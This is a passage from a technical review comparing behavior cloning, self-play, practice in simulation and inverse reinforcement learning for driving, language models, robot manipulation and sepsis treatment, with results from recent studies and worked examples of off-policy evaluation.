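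DriveMLP uses a reward calculated directly from the recording. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the learner's car and the place where the expert was at time $t$, and let $\kappa_t$ be the distance the expert covered in that time step. The position part of the reward is

$$e^{-\alpha \delta_t / (\kappa_t + \epsilon)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strictness and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the expert is standing still. With $\alpha = 1$, being half a meter off gives a reward of about 0.61 if the expert moved one meter, and 0.78 if the expert moved two. A second part compares speeds. This scaling is essential, because the score with reacting vehicles fell from 86.5 to 47.6 when the raw distance was used instead.

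Such a reward is defined only relative to one recorded trip, so it does not explain what the expert wanted and cannot be used to plan a trip somewhere else. DriveMLP is better understood as copying through practice, in which the policy learns to return to the expert's path after its own mistakes. Its training requires a model of the car and a simulator that replays the recordings.

Flow Planner, in the last row of the table, learned from recordings without practice and scored 51 points more than the small cloned network in the first row when others reacted, so the small network's score is limited evidence about cloning in general. Flow Planner also beat AIRL by about 25 points. DriveMLP led Flow Planner by 3.2 points with reacting vehicles and had almost no lead with replayed ones. On a second test set with replayed vehicles, Flow Planner led by 3.5 points. Canevaro and colleagues also applied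 their training to networks adapted from three other cloned planners, and the scores with reacting vehicles rose by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

Practice in simulation still seems worthwhile for a company that has a simulator. DriveMLP has about a sixth as many parameters as Flow Planner and runs more than 15 times as fast. When random noise disturbed the steering and acceleration, it lost much less of its score than a diffusion planner. Training it took about 4.7 times as much computation as training the same network by behavioral cloning.

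#### Self-play

The newest approach trains the policy by self-play, in which copies of the learner drive all the cars. Self-play needs no recordings of other drivers, but someone has to write the reward. GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. With a simple reward, a policy can develop driving habits that work with other copies of itself but not with people.

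Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a small cloned policy to prevent this. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training also adds the penalty

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right],$$

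where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the clone's. The average is over states that the learner visits. The penalty therefore does much the same as DAgger, with the cloned policy in place of a human who labels the learner's states.

In tests against replayed human traffic, self-play without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving to self-play lowered the rate to 0.7%. SMART, a leading imitation model, had a collision rate of 12.5% when trained on the same 30 minutes and 1.6% when trained on 52 days of driving. The combined method went off the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play.

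The combined method used much less human data, but it practiced for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, on maps and starting positions from real recordings. It also had an explicit penalty for collisions. The human data mostly showed how people behave, and a cloned policy was enough to represent that. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly uses a large imitation model to reward the self-play policy for human-like driving. This reward is close to the log-policy reward from the previous section, and neither method has to infer what human drivers value.

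In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained by self-play started near the edge of the road, slowed down and steered back to its lane, while the same planner trained by cloning drifted off. This is only one example, but it fits the theory of compounding error.

Self-play can also fail because of its reward. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Training with copies of the learner may not be necessary either, since *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over training one car by reinforcement learning among recorded and rule-driven vehicles.

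The driving results are clearer evidence for practice in a simulator than for learning a reward. The strongest policies combine this practice with a hand-written reward, a cloned policy or distance from a recorded path. Learned rewards have a smaller role, such as choosing the most human-like of several paths that other software has already checked.

### Text: where offline IRL is nearly free

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each token of an expert's answer, is behavior cloning with log loss. Foster and colleagues argue that cloning errors need not grow with length. Their argument can apply here because the actions are discrete and the same policy applies at every step, as long as the model is flexible enough to represent the expert.

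In text generation, knowing the exact dynamics gives IRL little extra information. The text that results from adding any token is already known, even if the expert didn't choose that token, but the demonstrations don't show how good the continuation would be.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning with GAIL and with a version of IQ-Learn. For text, they write the IQ-Learn loss as

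$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\lambda\big(V(s) + \ln\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \ln\pi(a \mid s)\Big].$$

The last term is the cloning loss, which is all that remains when $\lambda$ is zero. The expression in the large parentheses is the reward implied by the policy and values, so the first term is the penalty on large rewards described earlier. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is zero if the value falls by the negative log-probability of the chosen token, which is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for a token with a probability of 10%. The penalty links each choice to the text that follows it, while plain fine-tuning treats every token as a separate prediction.

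#### Accuracy, variety and cost

The comparison is unusually fair because offline IQ-Learn used the same pretrained models and expert answers as fine-tuning, without practice or extra information about the task. However, it had an additional setting, $\lambda$, to adjust, and it began with a short period of plain cloning.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarization and grade-school mathematics, and a small PaLM 2 model on summarization, mathematics and translation. IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly and the variety of answers more. The improvements were greater with less training data and with longer answers. On the smallest summarization datasets, fine-tuning began to overfit and its performance fell, while IQ-Learn's performance did not fall.

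Practice added little accuracy on the mathematics problems, although it made the answers more varied. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to the model's inability to remove a wrong token. Once it writes one, it cannot get back to exactly the text an expert would have produced, whereas a car that drifts out of its lane can return to it. A learner gains less from visiting its own mistakes if it cannot undo them. One remedy, used by a separate method called SequenceMatch, is to add an action that deletes the previous token.

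Having the model practice by generating new text also slows training. For the largest T5 model, an update took about 1.0 seconds with fine-tuning and 1.4 with offline IQ-Learn, and each round of practice added another 1.8 seconds. GAIL, which always needs new text, had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model and was very hard to stabilize on PaLM 2.

#### Whether the learned reward measures quality

If IRL has learned what makes an answer good, its reward should be higher for better answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For this test, they trained IQ-Learn partly on text it had generated.

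| Task | Measure of quality | IQ-Learn reward | Reward from plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Overlap with the expert's words (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Overlap with the expert's phrases (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The difference is large, but the last column is a weak test of what a cloned policy contains. Its reward comes from the model's raw scores for each token, which contain arbitrary constants like those in cascaded IRL's scores. IQ-Learn's penalty ties these constants together. The overlap measures also depend on similarity to an expert's answer, which is not quite the same as quality.

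The low correlation for mathematics matters more in practice. The score depends only on the final number, while the reward is summed over every token of the solution. When a program can check the answer, that check is a better reward than a learned one with a correlation of 0.17. A learned reward is more useful for summaries, essays and advice, where no simple check exists.

These results are for small models from 2024, and the gains may not be as large for the much larger models of 2026. The link between the two losses doesn't depend on model size, though, so the penalty is worth using if it improves the answers enough to justify about a third more computation.

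#### When the model uses tools

The dynamics become unknown again once a language model can search the web or run a program, because the next state includes whatever the tool returns, along with the old text and the model's command. A recording of an expert shows only what the tool returned for the expert's own commands. Conversations have the same problem, because the other person's replies are part of the state.

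This also affects the IQ-Learn penalty, which needs the average value of the next state. In plain text, each token leads to only one possible next state, so a single recorded step is enough. With a tool, the recording gives one result out of many, and squaring the difference adds an unwanted term, $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$. Suppose a search leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 4. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra penalty is $4\lambda$ on average, even if the reward is exactly right. Training can reduce it by making the two values more alike, which understates how much the search result matters.

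Practice also becomes more useful, because a model that receives an error message can correct its command and try again, much as a driver can steer back into the lane. If the tool is a program that engineers can run in a sandbox, the model can easily practice such recoveries. It cannot practice this way with a customer, and there may be no recordings of how customers reply to a bad message.

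## Large problems with unknown dynamics: robot manipulation and medicine

A robot arm reaching for a cup observes much less of what matters than a language model, which sees every word a customer writes. As *Physical AI* points out, an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and a failed attempt may damage the object. Hospital patients are even harder to predict, and doctors can't try out treatments just to collect data. In both fields, the learner has recordings but no trustworthy model of the dynamics and no list of features, so these are the large problems closest to the case where the dynamics and features are both unknown.

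### Cloned robot policies at scale

Most large robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a VLA as a model pretrained on web images and text, then adapted to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction. The adaptation usually uses behavior cloning, and the model usually outputs an action chunk.

#### Toyota's blind trials

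*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the LBM team at Toyota Research Institute, tests large-scale cloning. A large behavior model (LBM) is one policy cloned from demonstrations of many tasks. The team used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including 545 hours of its own on 532 tasks. It then trained the model further on each test task and compared the result with a network of the same design trained only on that task. The people who ran the 1,800 real-robot trials did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

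Pretraining helped on some tasks. In simulation, the pretrained policy was clearly better than the single-task policy on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed. On five long new tasks with real robots, such as coring and slicing an apple, it had a clearly higher success rate on two and completed more of the steps on four. The single-task policy never succeeded in setting a breakfast table, and the pretrained policy did better with only 15% of the demonstrations. Pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

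In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The cause is unclear, but some demonstrations began with a pause, and the team found that copying these pauses can make it hard for a robot to start. The chopsticks robot that stopped above its target had a similar problem.

The Toyota team also warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. At a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points with 50 trials and ±31 with ten. Even the team's own margins leave out random variation between training runs. *X2Real* (2026) points out that the number of robots and test sites limits real-world evaluation, which makes it difficult to run more trials.

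#### What more data buys

Xiaomi has used much more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with hand-held grippers, much like the grabber VINN's demonstrators used. The model then learned to control robots and follow ordinary instructions from about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots.

Xiaomi's researchers measured what the hand-held recordings contributed by pretraining versions of the model on up to 20,000 hours of them and then giving every version the same robot training. They tested each version on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places that were not in the training data.

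| Hours of hand-held recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 points and the last 10,000 added 6, so more data still helped, but by less per hour. With all 20,000 hours, increasing the model size from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters also raised success from 61% to 79%.

A larger network can't always make up for a small set of recordings. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters. On a real charger-insertion task with 303 recordings, its average error in predicting held-out actions was 0.0094, compared with 0.0095 for a version with 2 billion parameters. Policies with such similar errors could still have quite different success rates, as Wang's networks did.

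#### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

The success rate of a cloned policy depends heavily on the test. On LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, *NF-VLA* (2026) reports success in 1,967 of 2,000 trials (98.35%), compared with 96.85% for π0.5. But replaying the nearest demonstration without any new observations succeeds 70% of the time on LIBERO, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy can handle new situations.

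Success rates are much lower on RoboDojo, a benchmark of more than 42 simulated tasks with varied objects, layouts and instructions. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, π0.5 succeeds there 6.9% of the time. Xiaomi's model has the highest success rate in the comparison, at 13.9%, but succeeds only 3.6% of the time on open-ended instructions.

Real-robot results fall in between. Xiaomi trained its model and π0.5 further on 36 hours of demonstrations of four new tasks, such as refilling a printer. Over ten trials per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time and π0.5 40%. *LM-X* (2026) compares three VLAs on seven tasks, giving each model the same demonstrations and 20 trials per task. The LM-X model succeeded 73.5% of the time, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 50.7% and π0.5 36.4%. The three had different pretraining data, so the ranking doesn't show which design is best.

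### SAILOR: a learned reward, a learned model and practice

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, try to teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes without further help from the expert. Their method, SAILOR, starts with a cloned policy and learns how to correct it:

1. Clone a diffusion policy from the demonstrations and let it practice.
2. Train a world model on the demonstrations and the practice runs. This network compresses each observation into a short code and predicts how the code will change after an action.
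3. Train a reward network to give the expert's codes higher scores than the learner's.
4. To choose an action, let the cloned policy propose a plan of several steps. Try 256 random corrections to it inside the world model, and repeat the search around the ones with the highest predicted reward.
5. Carry out the first action of the corrected plan, then plan again.

Practice continues with the corrected plans, and the program keeps updating both networks. From time to time it also trains the cloned policy to imitate the corrected actions, so the policy needs less correction later.

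The reward network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[R(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R(z)],$$

where $z$ is the world model's code, along with a penalty that keeps the reward from changing too sharply. This is the widest-margin search of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with a neural network as the reward, so SAILOR is a form of IRL. It needs neither a given model nor hand-chosen reward features, because it learns the dynamics from data and calculates the reward from codes that it also learns.

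Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks with camera images, such as opening a door and sorting groceries into bins. It did better than a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations on every task and with every amount of data, from one demonstration to 100. On three of the tasks, they gave the cloned policy up to 200 demonstrations. Its performance leveled off after about 100 and stayed below SAILOR's, although SAILOR had five to ten times fewer demonstrations.

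They also checked whether the planner was exploiting errors in the learned reward. If it were, a more thorough search should find more of these errors and lower the true success rate. Performance did not fall even with eight times as many candidate corrections.

SAILOR was tested only in simulation, where it practiced for 100,000 to 500,000 steps per task. An attempt at the can-sorting task lasts at most 200 steps, so 500,000 steps is at least 2,500 attempts. A simulator can reset itself after each attempt, but with a real robot someone would usually have to put the can back.

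SAILOR also has two advantages over cloning, the inferred reward and the practice, and the comparison doesn't separate them. A second IRL method, which used a learned reward and practice but no world model, did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice, so the world model helps. But no method in the study practiced with a reward that only indicated whether the task succeeded, so the results don't show how much SAILOR gained by inferring a reward from demonstrations.

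Cloning plateaued at 100 demonstrations in the SAILOR study but was still improving after 20,000 hours of data in Xiaomi's, probably because Xiaomi's data was more varied. Each cloned policy in the SAILOR study learned only one task, so extra demonstrations probably added little new information, much like extra laps in the racing game. Xiaomi's extra hours included new rooms, objects and tasks.

### Practice with success labels

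The strongest evidence that practice improves large cloned policies comes from real robots, but people supplied the rewards. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, describes a method called RECAP. A robot attempts a task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

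RECAP turns the labels into a reward of −1 for every step until success, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A value network then learns to estimate how many steps remain from the camera images and the instruction. Suppose it estimates that 400 steps remain. After 50 more steps, 350 should remain, so if the new estimate is 320, the robot has saved 30 steps. If the new estimate is 380, it has lost 30.

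This difference is the advantage of the recorded actions. RECAP marks actions as good if their advantage is above a threshold for the task or if they are human corrections. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions with the mark as an extra input. When the policy controls the robot, its input always includes the "good" mark.

The last stage is still supervised learning on recorded actions, so RECAP is close to cloning with a quality label. It isn't IRL, because people label which attempts succeeded, so the program doesn't have to infer a goal from demonstrations.

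RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same policy before practice. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The robots practiced little by the standards of simulation. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. For box assembly, two rounds, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections, doubled successes per hour.

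These comparisons don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra data. They also lack a useful baseline that clones only the successful practice attempts. One test shows that labels can improve the robot's performance without new demonstrations or corrections. The robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with only collar-up folds counted as successes, it succeeded 97% of the time.

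#### Cloning the results of practice

Physical Intelligence's next system, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), went back to training one policy on recordings. Besides human demonstrations, the recordings now included failures and attempts by earlier policies, some of them trained with RECAP. Labels describe how long each attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. At run time, the engineers ask the policy for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

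This one policy matched the separate policies trained with RECAP for laundry, espresso and boxes, and was faster at varied laundry and box building. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

When Ai and colleagues removed either the quality labels or the recordings of earlier policies, performance fell on all the tasks that RECAP's specialists had learned. With quality labels, a policy can learn from poor attempts without imitating them at run time, which plain cloning can't do. But the earlier robots, not cloning, discovered the improvements that came from RECAP, by practicing while people judged the results.

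#### Reward models that learn from video

Labeling every attempt takes time, so researchers also train networks to estimate progress from video. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network on demonstrations and their instructions. The network is trained to score later frames in a successful demonstration higher than earlier ones. To create examples of failure, *ReWiND* plays part of a video backward, so that a robot about to grasp a cup seems to move away from it.

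This reward is learned from demonstrations, so the method is IRL in a loose sense, although the program doesn't look for a reward that would make the expert's actions optimal. Like one of Finn and colleagues' penalties, it assumes that the expert makes steady progress. This assumption suits putting a plate in a rack better than stirring a pot, where movements repeat and a late frame can look just like an early one.

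| System | Source of the reward | IRL? | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILOR | Differences between the expert's states and the learner's | Yes | 12 simulated tasks |
| ReWiND | The order of frames in demonstrations | Loosely | Simulated and real robot arms |
| RECAP | Success labels and human corrections | No | Laundry, espresso and boxes on real robots |
| π0.7 | No reward of its own; uses quality labels and RECAP's attempts | No | Many household tasks on several real robots |

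### How much of cloning's success is due to data?

Much of the success of these robot policies probably comes from the amount of data. Toyota and Xiaomi both kept the learning method the same and added data, and their policies improved. After 50 person-years of collecting data, a robot company would expect good results from any reasonable method.

Nobody has tried IRL on that scale. SAILOR learned each task from at most 100 demonstrations and trained for up to 36 hours on one GPU, so a comparison of its results on simulated tasks with those of the best VLAs would mainly measure differences in data and compute. A more informative experiment would train three copies of the same pretrained policy, one with more demonstrations, one with a success label, and one with a reward inferred from demonstrations, using the same hours of human work for each. Jain and colleagues suggest using pretrained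 policies and world models with SAILOR but leave this for future work.

Still, cloning benefits from being able to use so much data. Xiaomi's pretraining needed no robot, planner or practice, and the recordings could come from almost anywhere. An adversarial method such as GAIL would need practice in those homes and shops, or in a simulator of them. Offline IRL would not need practice, but its world model would have to predict accurately how liquids, cloth and cardboard behave, including after actions that nobody recorded. Cloning can also improve without more data. On a real robot, DARP doubled plain cloning's success rate with the same demonstrations.

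The evidence for adding practice is stronger than the evidence for inferring a reward. RECAP improved policies that already had a great deal of data, on real machines and long tasks, using labels that took a few seconds each. A person can see whether a shirt is folded or a box is finished, so inferring the definition of success from demonstrations would be wasteful for these tasks. An inferred reward seems more promising where success is hard to label, such as handling a frail person gently, but the large robot studies have mostly chosen tasks with a clear end.

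### Treatment records

Hospital records are much like robot demonstrations, since they list a patient's measurements, the treatment and the next measurements. But a learner can't make 600 attempts of its own on patients to find out what treatments do.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the most common medical test case. Every few hours, doctors have to decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. The best-known study, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), shows how researchers turn patient records into a decision process. It groups patients' measurements into 750 states, divides the doses into 25 combinations, and counts how often each state followed another over four hours.

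The dynamics then consist of about 14 million numbers, by the formula from the introduction. The roughly 17,000 intensive-care stays, with at most about 20 steps each, supply fewer than 350,000 transitions. Many combinations of state and dose are therefore rare or missing, especially those with doses that doctors considered dangerous. Using fewer states would make the counts more reliable, but it would put quite different patients in the same state.

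This study didn't use IRL. Its reward was whether the patient survived for 90 days, which serves as a success label. This label has a weakness that a label for whether a robot folded a shirt doesn't, because survival is known only long after the treatment decisions and depends on much besides them.

#### How medical IRL chooses features and handles dynamics

Several studies instead infer what doctors were trying to achieve. Yu, Liu and Zhao did this for breathing machines and sedatives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Mechanical Ventilation and Sedative Dosing in Intensive Care Units* (2019). They used Bayesian IRL to estimate how doctors weighted a given list of clinical criteria. The results suggested that doctors cared more about stable heart and breathing rates than about the oxygen criteria.

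That conclusion depends on which features are on the list. If doctors were responding to a patient's visible distress, which the records left out, their decisions could appear to depend on heart rate because it rises with distress. The same problem arises when roughness is missing.

*Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Yu, Ren and Liu, 2019) chose features from data. Small decision trees first identified the measurements most closely related to death, and deep IRL then estimated how much each one mattered to the doctors. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the features, but a measurement can predict death without influencing treatment, and doctors can also care about things that barely affect survival, such as pain.

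*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) avoids an explicit dynamics model. It first trains a network to imitate the doctors' decisions and predict the next state, and uses the network's internal representation to help learn the reward. A second network estimates feature expectations for new policies from the recorded transitions. The method needs only the doctors' records, but its estimates for treatments they rarely chose are extrapolations.

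Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) take a more direct approach in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. A model predicts what would happen to the patient under each treatment, and these predicted outcomes are the reward features. The learned weights might show how a doctor balances tumor size against side effects. Doctors can check such an explanation more easily than the weights of a neural network. However, the explanation depends on accurate predictions, which require records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

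#### Why agreement with doctors can't pick the better policy

When researchers can't try a learned policy on patients, they often measure how well it predicts what doctors did. This is a reasonable way to test imitation, but a policy can match doctors' choices more often and still lead to worse outcomes. Suppose that, for one kind of patient, 80% of doctors give a low dose and 20% a high one, and that 85% of patients would survive with the low dose and 90% with the high dose. Always giving the low dose would match the doctors' choices 80% of the time. Always giving the high dose would match them only 20% of the time, but five more patients in every hundred would survive.

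Agreement with the doctors also favors cloning as a metric, since it is close to what cloning maximizes. An IRL policy that corrected the doctors' occasional mistakes would score lower for each correction. If an IRL policy scored as high as the clone, that would show only that its reward can reproduce the same behavior, as the log-policy reward does.

Using survival doesn't automatically solve the problem. Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program recommended. This pattern can appear even if the dose has no effect. For example, 95 of 100 patients with mild illness and 60 of 100 with severe illness might survive whatever the dose.

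| | Received a low dose | Received a high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 | 10 |
| Severe cases | 20 | 80 |
| Survival of both groups together | 89% | 64% |

A program that recommends a low dose for everyone appears to save 25 patients in every hundred, but only because its recommendations match the doctors' decisions more often for healthier patients. Researchers can correct for severity of illness if the records contain it, but not for what a doctor noticed and never wrote down.

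#### Estimating a policy's value from old records

The standard correction is importance weighting, which relative entropy IRL also uses. Each patient counts in proportion to

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $b$ gives the probabilities of the doctors' choices. Komorowski and colleagues used a version of this method in addition to comparing mortality. It works in principle if the records contain everything relevant, but it quickly runs out of patients.

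If a new policy always recommends one dose, only patients who received the recommended dose at every step can be used to evaluate it. Over 18 decisions, if doctors choose that dose 80% of the time, about 1.8% of patients qualify, or around 300 out of 17,000. If they choose it half the time, the expected number is less than one. So we can use the records to evaluate a policy that differs slightly from the doctors' choices, but they provide almost no information about one that differs a lot, which is the kind that might be much better or much worse.

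The doctors' probabilities $b$ are also unknown, and estimating them is behavior cloning. Evaluating an IRL policy this way therefore requires cloning the doctors first, and small errors in the cloned probabilities multiply from step to step. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) studied these errors in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. On real medical records, neural networks gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A simple nearest-neighbor model, which looks up similar patients and counts what their doctors did, gave better-calibrated probabilities and better estimates of a policy's value. Non-parametric imitation can thus help evaluate medical policies, even when it isn't intended for treating patients.

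Researchers can also compare policies in a fitted model of patients, but the comparison can be circular. An IRL policy planned in that model will tend to look good when evaluated there, because the planner exploited the model's errors. Using a separate model for evaluation helps only if its errors are different. Simulated patients are useful for finding faults in a method because the right answer is known, but success with them doesn't show that a policy is safe for real patients.

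The best evidence would come from a randomized trial in which doctors consider the program's advice for some patients and not for others. Without a trial, researchers can use records from hospitals that occasionally change treatment for reasons unrelated to any one patient. In 2011, norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor for septic shock, ran short in the United States. Vail, Gershengorn and colleagues (2017) found that 39.6% of patients with septic shock died in hospitals during a shortage, compared with 35.9% otherwise. Such records show what happens after treatments that doctors would normally avoid. They also show doctors' second choices, which give IRL evidence that ordinary records lack.
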